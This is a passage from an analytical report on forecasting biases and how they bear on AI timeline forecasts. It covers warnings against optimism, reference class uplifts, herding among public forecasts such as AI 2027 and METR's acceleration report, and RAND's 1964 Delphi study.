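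Software professionals have produced the opposite result. Moløkken and Jørgensen (2003), in *Software Effort Estimation*, had twenty of them estimate the effort for a project individually and then in five groups of four. The group estimates were less optimistic than the average individual estimate and closer to the effort the real project had needed. *Combining Estimates with Planning Poker* reports a similar result from a working software project, where group estimates were less optimistic and more accurate than a mechanical combination of individual ones.

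The groups probably talked about different things. Moløkken and Jørgensen suggest that their groups identified more of the activities the project required. Testers and designers, for example, can each remember tasks the others forgot, which adds hours to the estimate. Students planning their own project together look forward to a shared success and perhaps have less specialised knowledge to pool. But five groups is a very small sample, and the two lines of research differ in too many ways to show which difference matters.

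Experience and incentives may matter too. In Messervey (2002), *The planning fallacy and group predictions*, people about to do an unfamiliar puzzle together overestimated how long they would need. In a second study, people who received past completion times and a cash incentive to be quick tended to underestimate the time they would need. The direction of the error therefore depended on the situation, and a blanket warning against optimism would have made the first set of forecasts worse.

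### Telling people about the bias

The simplest warning describes a bias and asks people to avoid it. Wilson, Houston and colleagues (1996), in *A New Look at Anchoring Effects*, tested several versions on 408 students, who copied an ID number and later estimated how many physicians the local phone book listed. Students who saw no anchor said 219 on average. Students correctly warned that large numbers raise people's estimates still averaged 487 to 539, depending on the warning's wording and timing. Students warned after making a first estimate, which averaged 745, lowered their answers but not nearly enough.

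One group received a false warning that large numbers would push their estimates down. Their mean estimate was 641, higher than the means of the correctly warned groups. The difference was only just significant, and it appeared in a comparison that singled out this group. Still, it suggests that people adjust their estimates in the direction a warning implies, even when the warning is false.

Wilson and colleagues explain why the correct warnings fell short. A person can undo a bias only if she wants to, knows she is biased, knows the direction and size of the effect, and is able to correct for it. The warnings gave the direction, but the students could not tell how much the ID number had changed their answers. They also thought it had affected other people more than them. A warning may convince a panel that forecasters are biased without convincing any member that she is biased herself.

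An early finding that warnings affect how people adjust from numbers they come up with themselves has not held up in larger studies. Epley and Gilovich (2005), in *When Effortful Thinking Influences Judgmental Anchoring*, reported from a study of 48 people that a warning changed answers to questions that bring a natural starting point to mind, such as the temperature at which vodka freezes, but not to questions where the experimenter supplied the number. Smith and Norris (2019), in *Forewarning Does Not Increase Adjustment From Self-Generated Anchors*, repeated the study three times with about 200 people each. The warning slightly increased adjustment away from the starting point once, reduced it once and made no difference once. Röseler, Bögler and colleagues (2024), in *Need for Cognition, Cognitive Load, and Forewarning do not Moderate Anchoring Effects*, found no effect of warnings on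 either kind of anchor in three replications of earlier studies, with 657 people in total.

In *The Effect of Accuracy Motivation on Anchoring and Adjustment*, a motive to be accurate moved people further from an anchor only if they were certain whether the answer lay above or below it. That certainty is hard to get when forecasting a future technology, and a warning against optimism may make forecasters feel certain without good grounds.

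### Wider ranges

A second kind of warning asks people to admit more uncertainty, without suggesting that the answer is higher or lower. Alpert and Raiffa, in *A progress report on the training of probability assessors*, asked people for ranges that should have missed the true value only 2% of the time, then showed them how often they had missed and urged them to widen their ranges. Misses fell by nearly half, but only to about one in five. People received the advice and the feedback together, so the wording alone may have contributed little.

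Software estimates have the same problem. Jørgensen and Gruschke, in *The Impact of Lessons-Learned Sessions on Effort Estimation and Uncertainty Assessments*, cite findings that ranges meant to contain the actual effort 90% of the time typically contain it 60% to 70% of the time. If the errors follow a bell curve centred on the estimate, the ranges would have to be 1.6 to 2 times as wide to reach 90%. Few people told to be less confident will widen their ranges that much.

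The advice can also be wrong. *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (2018) cites research by Mandel and Barnes in which analysts' strategic forecasts were underconfident and improved when the researchers made the probabilities more extreme. An analyst who gives a 70% probability to events that happen 85% of the time needs to be told that she is underconfident.

A forecaster who decides she has been too confident about a date should widen her range in both directions. If she expected a milestone between 2040 and 2060, she should now allow for 2033 as well as 2070. If she moves only the later end, she also makes her forecast later.

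### Arguments against a forecast

A third approach is to have forecasters list reasons why a number they have heard might be wrong. Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer (2000) asked car experts to value a used car after hearing a high or low price. Among experts who first listed such reasons, the difference between the high-price and low-price valuations was roughly two-thirds smaller. Forecasters can use this method without knowing the size of the bias or assuming that the number is too high or too low. They do need to know which number has influenced them, so they can question a price someone has just mentioned more easily than a date they have been hearing for years.

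The premortem, which the psychologist Gary Klein popularised, applies a similar idea to plans. Before a team commits to a plan, its leader asks the members to imagine that it has already failed, and each writes down why. People who would hesitate to criticise a colleague's plan can do so because the exercise requires it. In a 2010 experiment by Veinott, Klein and Wiggins, people assessed a plan for handling a flu epidemic, and a premortem lowered their confidence in it more than listing its pros and cons did. Lower confidence is an improvement only if people were overconfident, and the experiment didn't test whether the premortem made predictions more accurate.

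In a premortem, people assume bad news, so used alone it tends to push a forecast in one direction. A panel forecasting an AI milestone could run the exercise twice, first imagining that its predicted date proved far too early and then that it proved far too late.

Training in forecasting methods seems to do more than a warning alone. Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016) report in *Developing expert political judgment* that less than an hour of training improved Brier scores by 6% to 11% over a control group across four years of geopolitical tournaments. The training covered several techniques, including comparison with past cases, so the gain can't be attributed to any one of them. Still, a short intervention can help people who go on to make many forecasts and learn the results.

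### Correcting the number

Instead of warning forecasters against optimism, a client can adjust their forecast afterwards. Reference class forecasting, which Bent Flyvbjerg developed for large construction projects, does this in three steps. The analyst first chooses a class of finished projects similar to the new one. She then works out how far each project's cost or duration exceeded its forecast, which gives a distribution of overruns. Finally, she decides how much risk of an overrun is acceptable and raises the new estimate accordingly. Figures that Flyvbjerg and the consultancy COWI prepared for Britain's Department for Transport in 2004 imply that a rail budget must be raised by 40% to have an even chance of being enough, and by 57% to have an 80% chance.

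The UK Treasury has a simpler version in its guidance on optimism bias, which draws on a 2002 review of 50 large public projects by the consultancy Mott MacDonald. It gives an upper and a lower uplift for each type of project. The upper one applies when managers have done little about the usual causes of overruns, and the lower one when they have those risks under control. For equipment and development projects, which include new software systems, the uplifts for duration are 54% and 10%.

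Planners start from the upper figure and reduce it for each cause of past overruns that they can show they have dealt with:

**uplift = upper figure × (1 − share of past overruns whose causes the team has dealt with)**

Suppose a team expects a new system to take 40 months, and that poorly defined requirements account for 40% of past overruns and unproven technology for another 20%. The team has settled the requirements completely and tested about half of the technology, so it has dealt with 40% + 10% = 50% of the causes. Half of the causes remain, so the uplift is 54% × 0.5 = 27%, which is above the lower figure of 10%. The corrected estimate is 40 × 1.27, or about 51 months.

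The students whom Wilson and colleagues warned knew which way to adjust but not how far. This procedure gives both the direction and the size of the correction. It also works on people whose errors are deliberate. Buehler and colleagues point out that promoters of public projects may deliberately understate costs to win approval, and warning them about optimism would be pointless.

The accuracy of the correction depends on the reference class, and dividing fifty projects among several types leaves only a handful in some types. *Planning for the planning fallacy* describes two sets of projects, one of which showed little or no planning fallacy in either cost or duration. A 54% uplift would have made the estimates for that set much worse. Planners can also undo an uplift by lowering their first estimate when they know someone will raise it, and too large a budget may encourage them to spend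 more.

### The early predictions of AI

AI researchers have a well-known record of optimism. In 1958, Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but a computer did not beat the reigning champion in a match until 1997. In 1965, Simon wrote that machines would be able to do any work a person can do within twenty years, which is close to ESPAI's definition of HLMI. Marvin Minsky, another founder of the field, wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved within a generation.

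These predictions failed, but they may not have been typical. People repeat the boldest predictions because they failed so visibly. In the early 1970s, Donald Michie surveyed 67 computer scientists about when machines would reach adult human intelligence. Almost nobody expected it within ten years, and most answers were split fairly evenly among 20 years, 50 years and more than 50. Luke Muehlhauser, who reviewed the history for the funder Open Philanthropy in 2016, concluded that AI hype did peak between 1956 and 1973 but that later accounts commonly exaggerate it.

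In *How We're Predicting AI* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala gathered 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. The predictions varied widely, but more than a third put it 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. Armstrong and Sotala also reported that experts' predictions looked just like those of non-experts and like past predictions that had failed. They mainly advised forecasters to be much less certain, which means giving a wider range of dates and doesn't by itself favour later ones.

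One of those findings was a mistake. In 2016 Katja Grace of AI Impacts noticed that the published data didn't record who was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently misread a spreadsheet column about how each person had arrived at a prediction, and they agreed that this was an error. When AI Impacts sorted the predictors by occupation, researchers working specifically on general AI tended to give earlier dates than other AI researchers, and people outside the field gave later ones. So expertise was related to the dates people gave, but this doesn't show whose dates were better. Neither the wide disagreement nor the case for less certainty depended on the mistaken comparison.

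Using failed dates as evidence of optimism has a deeper problem. Until a milestone arrives, only predictions that were too early can have been proved wrong. Suppose the five forecasters said 4, 8, 12, 16 and 20 years for a milestone that was 10 years away. By year 9, two of them have been wrong, and a critic could cite the fact that both were too optimistic as evidence of hype. But the group's mean forecast of 12 years was too late. The failures of Simon and Minsky show that those two men were far too optimistic, but not that AI researchers as a group were, still less that today's forecasters are.

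Forecasts of a quantity on a fixed date are a fairer test, since the result can turn out higher or lower than expected. Most recent forecasts of this kind for AI benchmarks have predicted too little progress. A forecaster who had learned from chess to multiply every predicted wait for an AI advance by four would have made these errors far larger.

### When the error changes direction

A warning that names a direction helps only if the forecast still errs in the direction the warning assumes. Suppose a forecast is off by *d* years and the chance that it is too early is *p*. A warning against optimism makes the forecaster move it *s* years later. Then:

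**expected squared error after the warning = *d*² + *s*² − 2*sd*(2*p* − 1)**

Suppose a forecast is 5 years too early or too late, so its squared error is 25, and a warning against optimism moves it 3 years later. If there is an 80% chance that the forecast was too early, the warning reduces the expected squared error to 16. If the chance is only 60%, the expected squared error rises to 28, so the warning makes the forecast worse on average even though it probably moves it in the right direction. The best shift would then be one year. At 50%, any shift makes the forecast worse on average.

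Averaging a group's forecasts won't remove the error caused by a bad warning, because all the members hear it and shift in the same direction. A speaker who cites Simon's twenty-year forecast as a caution may also anchor the members on that number. The members may already have allowed for the history of hype, in which case the warning could lead them to correct for it twice.

The planning fallacy also concerns people's forecasts of their own work, whereas most AI forecasters are predicting someone else's. In the fifth study by Buehler and colleagues, students were too optimistic about their own assignments, and outsiders were too pessimistic about them. Recent AI forecasts look rather similar, in that company leaders expected their own progress a little too early and most outsiders expected it too late. The similarity may be a coincidence, because the outsiders in the study were judging a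 one-hour task with a known deadline, and company leaders have a financial reason to sound optimistic. Still, the similarity is a reason to doubt that a warning designed for project managers suits a panel of observers.

The right correction may also differ between questions asked on the same day. A panel can underestimate how fast benchmark scores will rise and overestimate how soon hospitals will change the way they work, since those changes depend on budgets, regulations and staff as well as on the technology.

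The warning experiments described here concerned phone books, freezing points and used cars, so they don't show how far a warning about hype would shift an AI forecast. An organiser could test this by randomly dividing a panel into four groups before asking questions that resolve within a year. One group would read about the failed predictions of the 1960s, another about recent underestimates, a third about both, and the last about neither. Comparing the groups' forecasts would show how much each warning moved people, and the results a year later would show whether it had made their forecasts more accurate.

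## How public AI forecasts influence later ones

People who forecast AI read each other's forecasts, and their dates often move together. They may be copying one another or reacting to the same evidence. The difference matters when judging whether their agreement suggests they are right, because ten people who copied one forecaster's date add no evidence for it.

### What each explanation predicts

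Suppose one forecaster expects a milestone in 2026 and another expects it in 2035. A famous researcher then says 2027 without offering any new data. If both forecasters partly copy the researcher, the first will choose a later date and the second an earlier one. If they instead see a test result showing that AI is improving faster than either of them thought, both should choose earlier dates.

If forecasters copy each other, their forecasts should also shift after prominent statements, cluster on round or famous dates, and differ little from each other. If they are responding to shared evidence, their forecasts should shift after results, and by more when the results are more surprising.

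None of these signs is conclusive. People who have never read a forecast also tend to give round numbers such as "10 years" or "20 years", so a cluster on 2027 is stronger evidence of copying than a cluster on 2050. Strong evidence can narrow the spread of forecasts as much as copying does. Prominent people also tend to speak up just after a striking result, so new evidence and copying often affect forecasts at the same time.

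### Repeated surveys

In the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), the date for a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2060 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in 2024. The date hardly changed between 2016 and 2022, although GPT-3 and several widely read forecasts of earlier dates came out in those years. It then moved 13 years earlier between summer 2022 and autumn 2023. ChatGPT and GPT-4 were released in that period, which is consistent with respondents reacting to the same new evidence. But in spring 2023 many AI researchers and executives also signed public warnings about advanced AI that contained no new data, so the timing is also consistent with respondents copying other people's views.

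The FAOL forecasts are weak evidence that respondents weren't just copying public forecasts. No famous forecast gives a date for the automation of every occupation, so respondents had little to copy. Yet the expected wait for FAOL fell by 35% between 2022 and 2023, close to the 37% fall for HLMI. In the next survey, it fell by 20% for FAOL and 25% for HLMI. Respondents seem more likely to have changed their minds about the pace of AI than to have copied somebody's date, though people can also pick up a view of the pace from others. ESPAI respondents also disagree far too widely about HLMI to have all copied a single forecast.

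LEAP asked the same people twice, which shows how individuals moved. In summer 2025 and again in spring 2026, its panellists forecast AI's impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver, on which credit cards rank at 7, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. The Forecasting Research Institute matched 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times:

| Group | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
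|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

If the experts and superforecasters had only been copying each other, the experts' mean should have fallen. The superforecasters could still have deferred to the experts, since their new mean is almost the same as the experts' old one. But if they had given the experts' forecasts the weight people typically give advice, they would have closed 39% of the initial 0.36-point gap between the groups. That is 0.14 points, or about a third of the superforecasters' rise.

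The superforecasters also gave earlier dates than the experts in spring 2026. For an AI that succeeds 80% of the time on software tasks that take an expert eight hours, their median was 2028, against 2030 for the experts. For AGI, the medians were 2047 and 2050 (both medians assume that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists). Hadshar reports that in the XPT four years earlier, superforecasters had expected a loosely similar milestone in 2060 and experts in 2046. Deference to the experts could explain why the superforecasters moved closer to the experts' dates, but not why they now give earlier ones.

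No influence on the panel was overwhelming. Of the matched panellists, 74% stayed within one point of their first forecast, while 15% rose and 11% fell by more than that. If a single strong influence, whether a result or a famous forecast, had moved the panel, fewer people should have moved in the opposite direction.

### The AI Futures Project's changing dates

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, publishes the reasons for its dates, so readers can see some of the copying. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, had a median of 2027 for AGI when the team began writing the scenario and 2028 when it came out in April 2025. The authors' dates then moved later, and moved earlier again in 2026. The table gives their medians for an Automated Coder, the project's name for an AI so useful that a company would rather lose its human software engineers than lose the AI.

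| Forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| Around January 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) attribute the April change mostly to results. METR had revised its measurements of time horizons, and new models had continued the fast trend, so Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He also cut the time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. On a steady trend, that lower requirement shortens the forecast by 1.6 doublings, or about six months. The three forecasters also gave a little weight to the predictions of researchers at AI companies, who continued to expect even earlier dates.

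The August update contains a case of deference that we can measure. Kokotajlo used a simple model of how much AI speeds up programmers. He put the current speed-up at 2 times and assumed that an Automated Coder would correspond to 20 times. The model assumes that the speed-up minus one doubles at regular intervals:

**months to wait = doubling time × log₂[(20 − 1) / (2 − 1)] = doubling time × 4.25**

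Surveys of Anthropic's staff implied a doubling time of about 3.6 months, which gives a wait of 15 months. Kokotajlo used 5 months, which gives a wait of 21 months, partly because he deferred to Lifland and another researcher, Ryan Greenblatt, who thought the doubling time was longer. Deference helped make this estimate about six months later, while his overall forecast was getting earlier.

### The METR report of November 2026

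The project's largest recent shift followed METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's researchers spent 11 weeks at the company and estimated that Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as before. They thought 1.3 to 3 times was plausible and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration.

Five days later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, called the report the biggest single reason for their new dates. All of them now expected a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, assuming that nobody deliberately slows development. A Superhuman AI Researcher is roughly an AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. Lifland's median had been about 2030, and Kokotajlo had given a 50% chance that one would arrive before 2029.

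This looks like a response to shared evidence. The forecasters calculated that METR's figures implied AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even the most aggressive version of their August model had given less than a 4% chance of an effect that large by November. If the measurement is right, a surprise that large should change a forecast substantially.

But most readers couldn't check the measurement, because Anthropic had redacted more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions as a way to avoid helping other companies go faster, but accepted that they made METR's work harder to check. Rodriguez notes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR itself says readers have to rely on its judgement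 more than would be ideal. Readers who changed their forecasts were therefore partly deferring to METR.

The blogger thezvi argues in *Quickly, There's No Time* that many people should have updated their views months earlier, since OpenAI and Anthropic had been describing rapid internal progress. A companion post, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that six weeks before METR's figure came out, Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times. Anyone who believed Anthropic's estimate should have found METR's only mildly surprising. On this view, METR's reputation influenced people more than its data did.

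The same number can deserve more weight when it comes from a more independent source. Anthropic has a stake in what people believe about its progress, while METR takes no money from AI companies and had seen test scores for three unreleased models. METR's independence has limits, though. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that METR depends on AI companies for access and has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to those companies' employees.

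Later that month OpenAI released more detailed data, which showed only a small increase in its own rate of progress on a similar measure. Forecasters who follow the evidence should have moved back toward their earlier forecasts, though perhaps only a little, since one company is enough to build a Superhuman AI Researcher. Those who had changed their forecasts mainly because people they respect were alarmed would have had no reason to move back.

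### Models that others adjust

A forecaster can reject a published date and still copy the reasoning that produced it. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, published a draft report that forecast when transformative AI would arrive, meaning AI with an impact at least as large as the Industrial Revolution's. She estimated how much computation it would take to train such a system, using comparisons with biology such as the computation a human brain performs. From this estimate and projections of the price of computation, the efficiency of algorithms and developers' spending, she calculated the chance that somebody could afford the training by any given year. Her median was about 2050, and she moved it to 2040 in 2022.

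Others could easily adjust this "biological anchors" model because each input is a separate number. Someone who expects computers to get cheaper faster can change that estimate and keep the rest. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* describes later versions that use newer trends and give dates around 2030, as well as an extension by Tom Davidson in which AI speeds up AI research. People who make these changes may disagree with Cotra's date but still accept that the amount of computation is the right thing to forecast.

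The XPT shows how much a model's structure can affect a forecast. Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute put superforecasters' forecasts of some inputs into Cotra's model and left her estimate of the computation required unchanged. This gave a chance of about 35% that the necessary computation would be affordable by 2070. When the organisers asked superforecasters directly for the chance of transformative AI by 2070, the median was 3.8%. Part of the difference comes from definitions, since the direct question required world output to grow by more than 15% in a year, and affordable computation doesn't guarantee that. But a reader who saw only the 35% might think superforecasters had roughly endorsed Cotra's view.

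*AI 2027* became a reference point. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* recommended it partly because an essay its co-author Daniel Kokotajlo wrote in 2021 had described the next few years fairly well. The title gave readers a date to remember, although the authors' median forecasts were already later than 2027 when it was published. When those medians moved even later, the *Irish Examiner* reported the change under the headline "AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity".

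Forecasters also measure AI progress against the scenario. In April 2026 its authors calculated that an Automated Coder would arrive in 2028 if events continued at about 65% of the scenario's pace. In November they described the speed-up at Anthropic as five months ahead of the scenario. Such comparisons are a convenient way to check a forecast, but they also lead people to start from 2027 and adjust. The authors' separate forecasts also serve as reference points. In a comment on the LessWrong copy of *Q1 2026 timelines update* (2026), one forecaster placed their own forecast between Kokotajlo's and Lifland's, then rechecked the numbers and found it was much closer to Lifland's.

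The most widely used reference point is METR's time horizon, which doubled about every seven months from 2019 to early 2025. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* argues that many people took the original study as confirmation that AGI would arrive within five years, although it contained little about AGI. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) used the measure more carefully. It assumed a doubling every 170 days and projected that AI would reliably do month-long tasks in about four years, but expressed doubt about extending the trend that far.

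### How many forecasts are there really?

Forecasters who use the same trend can all be wrong for the same reason, even if they disagree about many other things. For example, if AI can now do three-hour tasks 80% of the time, three forecasters might disagree about how long a task it must manage before it can automate AI research.

| Task length required | Doublings needed | Wait if the horizon doubles every 4 months | Wait if it doubles every 7 months |
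|---|---|---|---|
| One working month (167 hours) | 5.8 | 23 months | 41 months |
| Six working months (1,000 hours) | 8.4 | 34 months | 59 months |
| One working year (2,000 hours) | 9.4 | 38 months | 66 months |

If all three forecasters assume a doubling time of four months, their forecasts differ by only about 15 months. If the doubling time is actually seven months, all three forecasts are too early by about 18 to 28 months. Comparing the forecasts would not reveal this error, because they all rely on the same doubling time.

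Suppose the shared trend contributes an error with a standard deviation of two years, and each forecaster's own choices add an independent error with a standard deviation of one year. The variances are 4 and 1, so the errors of any two forecasts have a correlation of 4/(4 + 1), or 0.8. Clemen and Winkler's formula then implies that five such forecasts carry about as much information as 1.2 independent ones.

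Real forecasts overlap in this way. The AI Futures Project built its first model on METR's time horizons. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), a METR researcher then published a simplified version of that model. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam objects that several famous forecasts use the same METR data. Naam adds that OpenAI's figures on its own work show the length of tasks AI can handle growing much more slowly between June and October 2026. If Naam is right about real work, those forecasts share the error.

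Estimates from different methods may not be independent if the same people choose the assumptions behind them. In August, the AI Futures team estimated when the Automated Coder would arrive using time horizons, how much programmers had sped up, and company revenue. They found it somewhat encouraging that the three dates were similar. Three months later, they had to explain why their model had given such a low probability to METR's finding. The methods used different data, but they all fed into one model, and the same few people had chosen its other settings.

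*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* describes expert surveys, prediction platforms and models of computation as independent approaches, so it treats their common shift towards earlier dates as a stronger signal. On Metaculus, for example, the median forecast for AGI moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026, often after major model releases. But the people using these methods read each other's work, so their forecasts may not be independent.

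In its written rationale, one XPT team cited Cotra, the futurist Ray Kurzweil, the Metaculus community and the ESPAI survey, and concluded that it "may be wise to defer somewhat" to people who had studied the question. The team also cited dates from Holden Karnofsky, then at Open Philanthropy. Karnofsky had drawn on an expert survey and Cotra's model for his dates, so the team risked counting some of its evidence twice. The quotations that name particular forecasters all come from this team, so they don't show how common it was to rely on public forecasts.

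### Mistaken beliefs about what others think

People can also follow a consensus that doesn't exist. In *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) surveyed 67 experts about digital minds, which they defined as computer systems capable of subjective experience. They asked participants to estimate the chance that such minds would exist by 2040 and to guess the median answer of other experts in the same group. They paid participants more for good guesses.

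| Group | People in the group | Average guess at the group's median | Actual median |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI research and policy | 18 | 32% | 50% |
| Digital minds research | 18 | 42% | 50.5% |
| Philosophy, science and social science | 20 | 33.2% | 35% |
| Forecasting | 7 | 30.4% | 15% |

The AI experts underestimated their colleagues' answers by 18 percentage points, the only difference clearly larger than chance would produce. The forecasters overestimated theirs, but there were only seven of them. The four groups' average guesses all lay between 30% and 42%, while the actual medians ranged from 15% to 50.5%. People seem to have known little about how their own group differed from the others, and to have guessed a moderate number.

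Caviola and Saad suggest several reasons for the AI experts' mistake. The experts may have believed they had special insight, or thought others were too conservative. Social or professional pressure may also stop people from voicing early dates, making those dates seem rarer than they are. Or the experts may have guessed correctly about their field but forgotten that people who expect digital minds soon were more likely to take the survey.

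Misjudging what colleagues believe can change a forecast. Suppose an AI expert privately believes the chance is 60% and gives her colleagues' view the typical weight of 0.39. If she thinks their median is 32% when it is actually 50%, she will say 49% instead of 56%. When many people make the same adjustment and publish the results, the published consensus moves toward the one they imagined.

ESPAI has asked some respondents how much they disagree with the typical AI researcher about when HLMI will exist, and why. Comparing those answers with the respondents' own dates could reveal people who wrongly think their views are unusual. It couldn't measure the error as precisely as Caviola and Saad did, because the question doesn't ask respondents to guess the typical date.

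### When following was reasonable

Many people who moved their forecasts towards prominent AI forecasts had good reason to. Building a serious forecast takes months, and most panellists and survey respondents have other jobs. AI Futures moved its dates in both directions and explained why, so readers can learn something from a change in those dates. Most groups underestimated recent progress on AI tests, so following forecasters who expected faster progress would often have made their forecasts more accurate.

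How far to follow a public forecast depends on what the forecaster would have said if the facts were different. Kokotajlo and colleagues apply this test to company researchers who predict early automation. They argue that if nobody at the companies thought an Automated Coder could arrive by 2029, that would be a strong reason to doubt it, so the fact that some do must be at least some evidence for it, though that evidence may be weak. For example, there might be a 95% chance that at least one researcher would predict it if it were coming by 2029, and an 80% chance if it weren't. Hearing such a prediction should then raise a 50% belief to only about 54%, whereas hearing none would have lowered it to 20%.

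Following others can still weaken a group's forecast, as it did on Estimize. A reader who moves her forecast to 2027 because METR's report persuaded her may become more accurate, but her date is no longer independent evidence for the report. She can avoid misleading others by publishing both the date she would have given on her own and the date she gives after taking others' views into account.

### Data that would separate the explanations

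An experiment could distinguish copying from shared evidence more directly than these histories do. LEAP could randomly divide its panel into three groups before asking for a date. One group would see the AI Futures Project's latest dates, another the test results behind them without any dates, and the third neither. Panellists who already expected an earlier date than those published would be especially informative, because copying should make their forecasts later.

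Organisers could also ask forecasters for the estimates behind their dates. Someone who has learned from new results should change her estimate of the doubling time or of the ability required. If she changes only the date, she has probably taken it from somebody else.

Some evidence may already exist. Metaculus could compare how its users' forecasts moved after prominent interviews that contained no data with how they moved after test results that attracted little comment. The redactions in METR's report created two groups, the few people who saw the full evidence and the many who saw only the conclusions. If both groups changed their forecasts by the same amount, those who saw only the conclusions gave METR's judgement almost as much weight as they would have given the evidence.

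## What Delphi rounds do to a panel's forecast

In the Delphi procedure, experts answer the same questions several times without meeting, and see a summary of everyone's answers between rounds. Olaf Helmer, Norman Dalkey and others developed it in the 1950s and 1960s at the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation. *The Delphi Technique and Educational Planning* (O'Brien, 1978) recounts that Delphi's advocates claimed it reduces or eliminates the social and psychological effects of working in a group.

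### The steps

Panellists first answer a questionnaire alone. They can't influence each other's answers at this stage, so no cascade can start, but their errors can still be correlated.

The organiser then sends everyone a summary, usually the median and the quartiles (the values that mark off the lowest and highest quarters of the answers). The summary leaves out names, so a famous engineer's estimate counts no more than a junior colleague's. But the median is also an anchor, and probably a strong one, because it looks sensible and comes from a group of experts.

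Panellists whose answers fall outside the middle half of the group's answers give their reasons, which the organiser passes on without names. An argument can then persuade people even if its author is a poor speaker. But only panellists outside that range have to defend their answers, and they can avoid this by moving their answers inside it.

Panellists revise their answers anonymously, so they can change their minds without losing face. Anonymity also lets them give in to the majority without anybody noticing.

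The organiser repeats this for a set number of rounds, or until the answers stop changing or agree closely, then reports the last median. Stopping at close agreement is risky because the organiser may mistake agreement produced by the summaries for a sign of accuracy.

### What an honest median can change

The five forecasters in the first worked example answered 4, 8, 12, 16 and 20 years, and the correct answer was 10. If an organiser shows them their median of 12, and each moves 39% of the way towards it (the typical weight of advice), their new answers will be 7.1, 9.6, 12, 14.4 and 16.9. The range shrinks from 16 years to 9.8, and after two more such rounds it is 3.6. The median is still 12, so the panel's forecast is as wrong as before, although the panel looks far more certain.

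In any panel, people who move some or all of the way to the median never cross it, so the median stays where it was. When a Delphi median does move, there must be another cause. Panellists may have heard a good argument or learned a new fact, the organiser may have changed the question, or different people may have answered.

### RAND's forecasts of 1964

The best-known early Delphi was mostly about technology. Gordon and Helmer (1964) approached about 150 people for *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* and got answers from 82, including the writers Isaac Asimov and Arthur C. Clarke. Just over half were RAND staff or consultants. The respondents formed six panels, on scientific breakthroughs, population, automation, space, war prevention and weapons, and each panel received four questionnaires about two months apart.

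The science panel began by listing inventions that were urgently needed and feasible within 50 years, which gave 49 items. In the second questionnaire, panellists estimated the probability that each item would arrive in various periods, and the organisers worked out the year by which each item's chance reached 50%. They judged that the panel agreed well enough on ten items and asked again about 17 of the rest, rewording some. In the third questionnaire, they asked anyone whose date fell outside a stated range to give reasons, and in the fourth they reported the majority's date along with the minority's reasons.

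The automation panel's most ambitious question was at first about computers becoming the most significant intelligence on earth, and at least a quarter of the answers were "never". Gordon and Helmer then asked about a machine that comprehends standard IQ tests and scores above 150. The median answer was 1995, with the middle half from 1985 to 2025. For the last round they explained that "comprehend" meant only responding to questions printed in English, perhaps with diagrams. The median moved to 1990 and the middle half narrowed to 1984 to 2000. They present this as an example of how clearer wording can help a panel agree, but the panel was now forecasting a different and much easier achievement. A reader who saw only the first and last results might wrongly think that sceptics had been persuaded to accept 1990.

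The table compares some of the final forecasts with what happened. Where it gives a range of years, the panel's median fell within that range.

| Forecast | Median date | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic translation with correct grammar | 1974–1979 | Common from the late 2010s |
| Office automation displaces 25% of the work force | 1974–1979 | Nothing on this scale by then or in the next few decades |
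| A machine scores above 150 on IQ tests | 1990 | Not by 2000, the upper quartile |
| Newspapers sent electronically and printed at home | 1990–2010 | Online newspapers from the mid-1990s |
| Control of some hereditary defects by altering genes | 2000 | First clear successes of gene therapy around 2000 |
| World population of 5.1 billion | 2000 | About 6.1 billion |

The forecasts closest to today's AI were decades too early. Machines that could read IQ questions in plain English and interpret the diagrams came only in the 2020s. The population panel's forecast was too low because it expected growth to slow. Had growth continued at the early-1960s rate of about 2% a year, the population would have reached 6.4 billion by 2000, much closer to the true figure. So a single correction for optimism would not have suited all six panels.

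*How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?* (Bauman, 2020), RAND's own short review, counts automatic translation and the loss of some jobs to robots among the predictions that came true. This is generous, because the panels forecast dates, and a list of things that eventually happened doesn't show whether those dates were right.

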